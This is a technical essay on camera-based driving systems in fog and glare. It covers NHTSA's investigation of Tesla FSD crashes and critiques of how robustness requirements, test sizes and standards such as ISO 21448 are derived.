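Even a monitor that detects every foggy image may do so too late for a driver to respond. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 90 metres during a three-second warning. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the densest in the FogDrive dataset, an obstacle becomes visible only 1.7 seconds before the car reaches it. To give three seconds' warning, the monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself, before the obstacle appears.

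Suppose the car enters a fog bank and the monitor detects it immediately. If the driver takes over three seconds later and brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs another 56 metres to stop, which puts it 146 metres inside the bank. If a lorry were stationary 80 metres inside, the car would hit it after 2.7 seconds, before the driver took over. If the car instead braked automatically half a second after detecting the fog, it would stop after 71 metres, 9 metres short of the lorry. However, braking that hard could cause a rear-end crash, and every false alarm would create this risk without any benefit.

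A monitor that could recognise the fog bank from 100 metres away would give the driver control just before the car entered it. Low speed also helps, because at 50 km/h the distance travelled in three seconds plus the braking distance is 54 metres, about as far as a person can see in this fog. Low sun is harder to anticipate from images because it can blind the camera suddenly as the car rounds a bend, but software could calculate the sun's position from the time and the car's location and heading.

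These figures assume that the driver reacts only to the warning. An attentive driver would see the fog and might take over sooner. One question in the American investigation is how far a manufacturer can count on drivers to do this.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone while the driver supervises. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began an investigation of FSD covering about 2.4 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four cars had crashed with FSD active after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The agency knew of the crashes because its Standing General Order requires manufacturers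 to report certain crashes involving driving automation.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* describes as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers had revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, so vehicle detection and camera monitoring both failed. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

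NHTSA narrowed its allegation between 2024 and 2026. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, the allegation was that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. This narrower version matches the usual rule that a system must recognise when it is outside its operational design domain (ODD). With FSD, however, the driver is responsible for choosing suitable conditions, and NHTSA wrote in 2024 that the drivers in the first four crashes might not have known this.

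Tesla introduced its degradation detection in 2021, when it began to phase out radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted the report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but Newsday (2026) reported that Tesla had told regulators those three would not have occurred. Even that would leave six crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

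### The measurements NHTSA requested

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, shows what a regulator would want to know about a monitor. It defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as light sources or airborne particles that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera.

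The definition depends on the system's performance, so the same haze can count as reduced visibility for one car and not for another. That makes sense for judging whether a particular system detected its own limits. For comparisons between cars, NHTSA also asked Tesla for any physical measures it has, such as visibility range and fog density.

The agency wants to know, for clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how far away FSD can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or, failing that, explain how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions. An engineer could use these distances to calculate the highest speed at which the car can stop within the range it sees, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian at 20 and 40 metres.

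NHTSA also asked Tesla to split the warning time into four intervals: from an obscurity first coming into view to its recognition, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. If recognition took one second and the alert another half second, a car at 30 m/s would travel 45 metres before the driver was alerted. If the driver then took three seconds to brake, the total would be 135 metres. Tesla must also say which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

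NHTSA also asked about two pieces of Tesla software, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. It requested their classification thresholds, their counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training images with fog, glare or dust. These requests suggest that Tesla trains its monitor on labelled examples of bad visibility, unlike the monitors that Keser and colleagues tested. Such training can help a monitor recognise the conditions in its examples, but it may not help with others.

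The agency appears to be aware of the trade-off between false alarms and misses. It asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce unnecessary braking or slowing in reduced visibility, and any effect those changes had on missed detections. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. If the alert often sounded for no reason, a gentler version might annoy drivers less and keep them from ignoring it, but it would also be easier to overlook in real fog.

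Drivers may also have got their idea of FSD's limits from advertising. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed this would have little reason to take over when snow hid the road, so the monitor's warning would matter more.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on individual crashes and past design changes, but not for those on detection distances and alert intervals. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had apparently announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation, and Tesla's answers were not public.

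### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In messages published by Electrek, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar. When the two sensors disagree, the software has to rely on one over the other. Ordinary radar can't measure an object's shape or exact direction well, so it may report a metal sign above the road in much the same way as a stationary car. Relying on the radar would then make the car brake for the sign, but the radar contributes little if the software ignores it in such cases.

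Research on combined sensors gives this argument some support. Dark camera images made the BEVFusion detector slightly worse than its lidar-only version, so adding a sensor with a poor signal can make detection worse. But the camera was the sensor with the poor signal, and the same can be expected in fog. Radar waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does, and sun glare doesn't affect them. Radar could therefore reduce safety slightly on clear days and still prevent crashes in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating. Musk's claim is about the overall probability of a crash, so it could be true even if a camera-only car were much worse in fog.

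Musk also conceded to Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's author replied that it did, and Musk did not answer on that point. During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA a document called "Radar Saves Us", which may cover the same question. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows that radar catches situations cameras miss, but the contents are not public and Electrek is guessing from the title.

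Another argument for cameras, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* attributes to Musk, is that people drive with their eyes. This is a good reason to think cameras can be enough wherever a person can see well. In thick fog, a sensible person notices that they can't see and slows down. A camera-only car has to do the same, and NHTSA is concerned that FSD did not.

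According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network receives raw readings from the camera sensor, before the usual processing turns them into a picture for people. NHTSA has asked for a technical description of the method, test results and a list of the cars that have it.

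If so, the benefit could be real but limited. An ordinary picture has 256 brightness steps, while a sensor with 12-bit readings distinguishes 4,096. In the earlier fog example, a pedestrian's coat and the wall behind it differed by only 4 steps at 50 metres. In 12-bit readings, the same difference would be about 64 steps, so rounding would no longer erase it. But the sensor's noise would remain, and it would also span more steps on the finer scale. Raw readings also can't restore detail where direct sun has driven a pixel to its maximum, or where dust has blocked the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. Those assessments would be better evidence than the general claim.

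### When there is no driver to warn

A driverless taxi has no driver in the car to take over when its cameras fail, so it has to slow down or stop by itself. The operator also has to decide in advance when to keep its cars off the road, as Waymo did before the forecast storm with its second San Francisco pause in November 2026.

Permits can set similar limits. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Waymo and Cruise to start commercial services in 2021, it approved their cars for rain and light fog. That rules out dense fog, but "light fog" with no visibility given in metres is as hard to check as "severity 3" in a corruption benchmark. An operator would have to choose a minimum visibility, measure visibility along its routes, and call the cars back before it fell below that minimum.

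A recall corrects a fault in the product, unlike a pause, which responds to temporary conditions. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis in May 2025 over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. That recall is not evidence of how the cars behave in bad weather.

In May 2025, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about its plans for a driverless taxi service in Austin and reminded the company of the open investigation into visibility. The agency asked how the taxis would stay safe in sun glare, fog, airborne dust, rain and snow, according to Smart Cities Dive. If the taxis used the same degradation detection as FSD, a late alert would be even more serious, because there might be nobody in the car who could act on it.

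### What the crash reports leave out

The nine crashes show that the failure occurs on real roads, which no benchmark can do, but not how often it occurs. Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because many of their drivers may rarely use FSD, and fewer still use it in fog. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if FSD had covered 10 million miles in such conditions, but 0.09 if it had covered 100 million. In its July letter, NHTSA requested mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by weather, so even a complete response would not provide the mileage needed to calculate this rate.

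The crash rate is also uncertain because there were only nine crashes. If we treat them as independent random events, that count is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance. To compare this rate with that of human drivers, we would also need to know how often they crash in equally bad glare, fog and dust.

Crash reports cannot provide the monitor's miss rate either. When the monitor recognises fog and the driver takes over safely, there is no crash to report. The nine cases therefore include failures but no successes, and they would look much the same whether the monitor caught 50% or 99.9% of dangerous situations. Tesla's internal counts of correct alarms and misses could provide the miss rate if the company tested on images representative of real driving.

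The cause of an individual crash can be unclear. A car may hit a stationary vehicle in fog because the detector missed it, because the planner was going too fast, or because the driver had looked away, and often several of these are true. Tesla's estimate that its update may have affected three crashes depends on reconstructing what the software would have done and how the driver would have responded. The number of crashes also depends on which ones are considered relevant. In 2024 NHTSA counted crashes if FSD had been active in the preceding 30 seconds, and in 2026 it shortened this window to 15 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 450 metres in 15 seconds, so some of the counted crashes could have happened well after the driver took over.

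Some crashes are probably missing from NHTSA's count altogether. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD active, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA lists official reports or the media as the source for seven of the nine crashes, and Tesla as the source for two. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) examined crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

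Outsiders can check little of this because most of the details are secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its marked answers confidential permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and others could use them to smear its brand. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight more reported incidents. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), one response has no public version because the confidentiality request covers all of it.

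Redaction also limits what the public can learn from newer crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers three more deadly crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly active. Without the crash narratives, readers may be unable to tell whether poor visibility played a part. The Washington Post went to court to obtain such records. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions can stay confidential. The judge was not persuaded that NHTSA had shown any harm from releasing operational design domain data.

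## Writing robustness as a testable requirement

A testable robustness requirement states the conditions, what counts as a failure and how often failures may happen. "Robust to bad weather" is untestable because no result could contradict it. Similarly, a detection distance measured in fog is evidence for a safety case only if someone has decided what distance is enough. Engineers have tried to derive such limits from what people can see and from how often a car may fail, and some published attempts give enough detail to check the arithmetic.

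### If a person can still see it

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from a simple rule: if a change to an image doesn't alter a person's decision, it shouldn't alter the model's either. To apply the rule they need one scale for all kinds of change, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening helps in a dark image but washes out a bright one. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of how much of an image's visible information survives in an altered copy, and define the visual change as

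$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

They set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. It approaches 1 as the content disappears.

The rule leads to two requirements, each with its own upper limit on $\Delta_v$. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be right at least as often on images changed up to the limit as on the originals. Prediction-preservation, a form of perturbation robustness, requires the model to keep its original answers as reliably as it does when the change is barely visible. A developer can check prediction-preservation without labels.

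To find the limits, Hu and colleagues showed ImageNet photographs to about 2,000 people online, for a fifth of a second each, and asked whether each one showed a car. They used eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, and collected about 80,000 answers, half of them for unaltered images. The limit is the amount of visual change at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. For correctness, it was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes.

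None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. With added noise, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, so its error rate almost doubled. A model passed only if its measured drop in accuracy plus a margin of 1.645 standard deviations was zero or less. ResNet-50 failed because its drop was 0.45 percentage points and its margin was 1.0 point.

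A model that was equally accurate on noisy and clean images would pass this test only about one time in 20, because it would have to do better on the noisy ones by luck. ResNet-50 could have gained at most 0.47 points by getting every noisy image right, which would probably still not have been enough to overcome the margin. The failure of all 13 models is therefore weak evidence that they are unsafe. A more usable requirement would permit a small drop in accuracy, say half a point, and specify enough test images to measure it.

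Both requirements are relative, so a model that is equally bad in clear air and in fog can pass. A safety case would also need an absolute limit. The human limits depend on the images used. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras. Drivers can also look for longer than the fifth of a second these participants had, and would probably tolerate more degradation. The eight image changes tested did not include fog, rain or snow.

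In a later, larger experiment, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 7,718 people and 21 models on 14 corruptions, using the full range of visual change. No model matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. In very heavy Gaussian noise, however, the three best models beat people, so a requirement based on human accuracy there would be lower than what existing models can already achieve.

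Shen and colleagues also found that the five severity levels of ImageNet-C leave large gaps in the range of visual change, covering only a third of it for motion blur. People handled different kinds of noise about equally well, but most models did better with one kind than another. One human experiment can therefore set the limit for several kinds of noise, but the developer still has to test the model on each.

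### A stop sign in 95% of frames

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide published by BSI, the British standards body, derives numerical requirements for a stop-sign detector from the driving task. The example illustrates ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Hawkins starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without giving a figure, then considers how many signs a car meets, how many frames the software needs to confirm one, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. The resulting requirement is that the detector must correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.

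At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames at 30 frames per second. The requirement therefore allows an average of about nine missed frames per sign, which do no harm if they are scattered. But because the 95% is an average over all frames, a detector would also meet the requirement if it found 95 of 100 stop signs in every frame and never found the other five, and the car would drive past those five.

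The requirement for false detections shows how easily wording can go wrong. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits false detections in up to 99% of those frames. Hawkins presumably means that the component must correctly detect no sign in more than 99% of them.

Hawkins then combines these requirements, along with a limit of 1.2 metres on errors in the sign's position, into a single target for the developer, an mAP of at least 0.90. Meeting this target doesn't guarantee that the detector finds 95% of signs, as the original requirement demands. A detector that finds 90 of 100 signs and draws no false boxes has an average precision of 90% by the simplest formula, but it misses twice as many signs as allowed. Hawkins says that the developer must justify the threshold, for instance by converting box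 overlap into metres, but leaves that calculation to them.

For robustness, the detector must keep an mAP of 0.90 over these conditions:

| Feature | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

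Hawkins tested the chosen model with DeepCert, which searches for the haze level at which a network fails. The model held 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5. The table doesn't define "high" fog with a number, so nobody can tell whether 0.5 is enough.

Haze at 0.5 halves contrast. By the fog formula, this is roughly equivalent to viewing a sign 80 metres away when visibility is about 350 metres. The "light" fog in FogDrive is much thicker, with visibility of 165 metres, and halves a sign's contrast at 38 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 55 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 m/s². In FogDrive's light fog, it might therefore have to brake much harder for a sign that it recognised late.

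Hawkins also wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hu and colleagues use a similar human baseline, but Hawkins has no experiment showing how well drivers do, so the model's limit of 0.5 can't be compared with human performance.

### Half a million images

The table contains 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. This is an upper limit on how many need data, because Hawkins requires data for every "viable" combination and some may never occur.

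To see how much data a test needs, suppose that the detector fails on a share $p$ of independent samples. The chance that it gets $n$ of them right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 1% or more, this chance would fall below 5% once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

About 300 samples without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 1%. Showing this for each of 1,728 combinations takes about 518,400 samples.

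The example's dataset has about 52,000 images, a tenth as many. Spread evenly, they would provide 30 per combination, and 30 correct answers only show that the failure rate is below about 10%. Even this overstates what the dataset can show, because most of the images are for training and they cover 43 classes of sign. If the classes were equally common, there would be about 1,200 images of stop signs, less than one per combination.

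Testing for a failure rate under 5%, in line with the 95% requirement, takes 59 failure-free samples per combination, which is still about 102,000 samples in total.

A rule that permits no failures also rejects good detectors. A detector that failed on only 0.1% of samples, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still fail at least once in about 450 of the 1,728 combinations. The developer could permit one failure per combination, but would then need 473 samples for each instead of 299, which is more than 800,000 in total.

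The samples must also be independent, and consecutive frames are not. Three hundred frames cover ten seconds of video and show perhaps one or two signs. Collecting half a million samples therefore takes roughly half a million separate encounters with a sign.

Hawkins fills gaps in the data with artificial images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. This makes the numbers achievable, but the statistical confidence then applies to generated weather. The comparisons with real photographs showed that a detector can have a much higher error rate in real weather.

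### From 100 million hours to a single frame

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) begins with a target for the whole car. Its example is a camera-based system that keeps a car in its lane on an American highway at 31 m/s. The car must stay within its safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. Showing this directly would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or 34,000 years.

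The study breaks the target down into steps. The lane is 3.7 metres wide and the car 1.8, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side of a centred car. From this geometry, the study derives that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The permitted probability of such an error is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The study's other limits imply 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

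The network that finds the lane markings must therefore have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision (the share of its detections that are correct) above 0.995. A developer can test these in an afternoon, since confirming a recall of 0.910 with 95% confidence takes only 32 independent samples without a miss. The safety argument therefore depends almost entirely on the steps that convert the hourly target into requirements for each frame.

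The least convincing step concerns accuracy. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of failing through all 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They recognise that errors persist from frame to frame, and assume that the failure rate $P$ grows by 5% with each frame. They don't print the equation, but the following one reproduces their result:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} \left(1.05^{\,i}\,P\right) < 6\times 10^{-10}$$

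It gives $P < 0.027$, so the accuracy must be at least 0.973. However, at $P = 0.027$ the terms cannot all be probabilities, because they exceed 1 from the 76th frame on and the last is about 28. The table shows how the permitted error rate changes with the assumption.

| Assumption about the 143 frames | Permitted error rate per frame |
| --- | --- |
| Errors are independent | 86% |
| The error rate grows by 5% per frame but stops at 100% | 24% |
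| The error rate grows by 5% per frame without limit | 2.7% |
| An error in one frame persists in all of them | 0.00000006% |

The same safety target can thus justify a detector that is wrong in most frames or demand one that is almost never wrong.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then lower the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, which raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%. They say they balanced the derived figure against safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline tests. One such safeguard is the lane tracker, which can extrapolate from earlier frames for up to 0.94 seconds. But they don't calculate how many errors this would absorb, or explain why they chose 0.889 rather than 0.85 or 0.95. An error rate of 11.1% would pass if the growth stopped at 100%, but that isn't the study's argument. Without a calculation to support it, 0.889 is an engineering judgement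 that can't be traced to the figure of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

The limits on recall and precision come from the stricter error rate of 2.7%, but a detector can meet both and still exceed that rate. Lane markings are visible in nearly every highway frame, so a detector that only just met both limits would be wrong in about 9% of frames.

The last requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected markings to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a root mean squared error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres that the car can tolerate.

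The study's definition of robustness is more useful than its thresholds. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into parts, such as sunny highways and rainy highways, and set performance requirements for each part, so a good score in sunshine can't compensate for a bad one in rain. They add parts until they have covered the whole ODD. Engineers can leave out a factor that doesn't affect the model, such as air temperature, but must record that they did so. The study derives thresholds for only one part, so those for rain or fog still have to be derived.

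### When fog makes frames fail together

An example from aviation shows how far a per-frame rate can mislead. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The system may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. It examines 12 frames and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai treats the frames as independent and requires the network to miss a sign in no more than 10% of images. The system overlooks a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more frames, which has a probability of

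$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,0.1^{\,i}\,0.9^{\,12-i} \approx 0.00005$$

This is four times better than the target. But suppose a tenth of approaches happen in fog, where the network misses the sign in 80% of frames, and the rest in clear air, where it misses 2.2%.

| Conditions | Frames missed | Signs missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air (90% of approaches) | 2.2% | almost none |
| Fog (10% of approaches) | 80% | 98% |
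| All approaches | 10% | 9.8% |
| Pai's calculation with independent frames | 10% | 0.005% |

The network meets the requirement of 10% per frame, but the system misses almost 2,000 times as many signs as the calculation predicts. Checking 12 frames protects against random errors but not against fog, which affects all 12.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive frames are not independent, but argues that engineers may still assume independence when they set a requirement, provided they test the finished system on real image sequences and against the original target. That test would expose the problem with fog, but it removes much of the benefit of a per-frame requirement. Pai calculates that checking the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points at 99.9% confidence takes 26,393 independent images. Each of those images has to come from a separate approach, and the developer could demonstrate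 the original target at the same confidence with about 34,500 approaches and no missed sign.

For a car, the length of a gap in detection can matter more than the number of missed frames. In a simulation of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75% did not further reduce collisions. The duration of the gaps had a much larger effect. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stationary car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of missing the car in all of a given 14 frames would be 10⁻¹⁴. At the 80% miss rate in the fog example, it would be 4.4%.

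Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, therefore define a hazard as a pattern of errors in a particular driving situation. For a car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, the pattern might be missing an approaching vehicle for long enough to start the turn. They then split the probability of the pattern by the conditions $c$ that affect perception:

$$P(\text{pattern}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{pattern}\mid c)$$

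A separate term for fog keeps an average from hiding the 98% in the table. The developer must also estimate how often the car drives in fog, and weather records can help.

### A human baseline or a calculated risk

Hu and colleagues' method sets how much degradation a model must withstand, such as how thick the fog may be. A calculation from a crash target sets how often the model may fail. Neither method sets both limits, so they work better together than as alternatives.

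A human baseline is easy to explain and needs no crash statistics, but people crash in fog too. In fog so thick that nobody could see a pedestrian at 40 metres, this baseline doesn't require the model to see one either, yet the car must still avoid hitting anyone. The limit of human sight is more useful as a boundary beyond which the car must slow down.

A calculated threshold is tied directly to harm, but it depends on many assumptions about traffic. In the highway example in *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), only 19.9% of severe perception errors can lead to a vehicle failure, because the others don't coincide with a dangerous situation. A target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would then permit about 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe errors per hour. This calculation assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently, but fog can cause both at once by hiding vehicles and making the traffic ahead brake.

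With invented numbers, a combined requirement for a car at 60 km/h might read: "At every visibility of 100 metres or more, the system shall confirm a pedestrian in the car's path at a distance of at least 40 metres in all but one in 1,000 approaches, and shall not then lose the pedestrian for more than 0.3 seconds. At lower visibility, it shall drive slowly enough to stop within its confirmed detection range." The 100 metres could be informed by human experiments, the 40 metres by braking distance, and the one in 1,000 by a crash target. The requirement counts approaches rather than frames, so multiple failed frames in the same approach count as one failure. Testing it would take about 3,000 approaches without a failure at each visibility.

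### Fewer combinations

Each condition takes 3,000 approaches to test, so the number of conditions must stay manageable. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit it using situation coverage, the share of possible situations that a set of tests includes. Here, a situation is a combination of camera problems, such as a scratched lens with a loose mounting. Experts list the problems, give each two or three levels, and rule out combinations that can't occur. Each remaining combination becomes a condition under which the detector must meet its performance requirement.

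Shahbeigi and colleagues sort 22 problems into five groups and make a separate grid for each:

| Group | Example | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing differences | misaligned lens | 72 |
| Ageing | deteriorating lens | 36 |
| Use | dirt or scratches | 108 |
| Environment | low light | 12 |
| Other parts of the car | distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

The separate grids contain 252 situations in total, which would take 75,600 samples at 300 per situation. Combining every row of each grid with every row of the others would produce about 80.6 million situations and require about 24 billion samples.

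Almost all of this reduction comes from keeping the groups separate. Multiplying the levels in the study's list gives 144 combinations for the use group and exactly the published numbers for the other four, so ruling out impossible combinations removed only 36 situations. As a result, no test combines problems from different groups. For example, the grids don't include a dirty lens at night, because dirt on the lens belongs to use and low light to the environment. They also omit problems that only cause dropped frames, although a few lost frames can lengthen a dangerous gap in detection. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave it to future work to decide which situations are critical enough to test first.

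Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. For Hawkins's six features, about 20 well-chosen combinations include every possible pair, such as high rain with a badly damaged sign. At 300 samples each, they require 6,000 samples instead of 518,400. However, 20 combinations can't include every set of three values. Hawkins added images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light because experts considered such mixtures especially hard, and a developer who tests pairs would also have to add them by hand.

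Testing situations systematically doesn't necessarily find more faults than testing them at random. In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) put faults into a simulated car's software, for example by making it ignore detections with a confidence below 0.80 instead of 0.70. They tested the car at a junction in varied weather, choosing the situations either systematically or at random. They expected the systematic method to do better on these subtle faults, but random testing revealed more failures. The experiment covered only one type of junction and a few faults, so the result may not hold for real cars.

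A grid can still show an assessor which conditions nobody has tested, whereas random testing may leave coverage of those conditions to chance. But it doesn't directly give the failure rate on the road. If a developer tests 300 approaches in clear daylight with no failures and 300 in fog at night with 30, the average failure rate is 5%. If only 1% of real approaches happen in fog at night and the rest in clear daylight, the estimated rate on the road is 0.1%. The requirement for fog at night should still apply to the 10% measured there, because that is the risk to a pedestrian crossing the road on such a night.

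## What standards, regulations and track tests demand

The requirements for stop signs and lane markings both depended on figures that engineers had chosen themselves. Most standards for driving software specify what a developer has to analyse, test and document, but do not set a permitted failure rate. Track tests have fixed pass marks but cover few conditions. The new American test for pedestrian braking includes darkness but excludes low sun, fog and rain.

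### One pedestrian in low sun

Suppose a car is driving at 60 km/h into a low late-afternoon sun. A pedestrian steps into the road, but glare washes out that part of the image and the detector misses them.

If a broken wire had cut off the camera, ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, would apply. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be (S), how often the car is in the relevant situation (E) and how hard it is for the driver to prevent the harm (C). Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table. Life-threatening injuries (S3) in a situation of medium probability (E3) that a driver can normally control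 (C2) give ASIL B. Without a driver to intervene (C3), the level rises to C. The least critical combinations are labelled "QM" instead of getting an ASIL, and they require only ordinary quality management.

In the low-sun example nothing is broken, so the failure falls under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In its introduction, ISO (2022) lists a lack of robustness to varied sensor input or environmental conditions as one possible cause of hazardous behaviour, and notes that this is particularly relevant to machine learning. Low sun is a "triggering condition", meaning a condition that sets off an unsafe reaction. The detector's weakness in glare is a "performance insufficiency". The accident happens only when both are present, so the developer can work on either. They could train a better detector, make the car drive more slowly towards low sun, or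 have it return control to the driver in time.

The developer then needs an acceptance criterion, which is the amount of risk that is tolerable, and a validation target, which is the test result that would show the car meets the criterion. ISO's examples use letters in place of figures, with a criterion of one accident per X kilometres and a target of no hazardous behaviour during a run of Y hours.

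If the manufacturer sets X at 10 million, confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million kilometres without an accident. If the car drives towards low sun for 1% of that distance, the run includes 300,000 kilometres in the condition that triggers the failure. A midday run of the same length would include none but would still meet a target that specified only distance.

The developer therefore has to define low sun. ISO 34503 provides categories for describing an operational design domain (ODD), and low sun belongs under environmental conditions. But "low sun" alone is as vague as "light fog". A testable description would give angles, such as a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the direction of travel.

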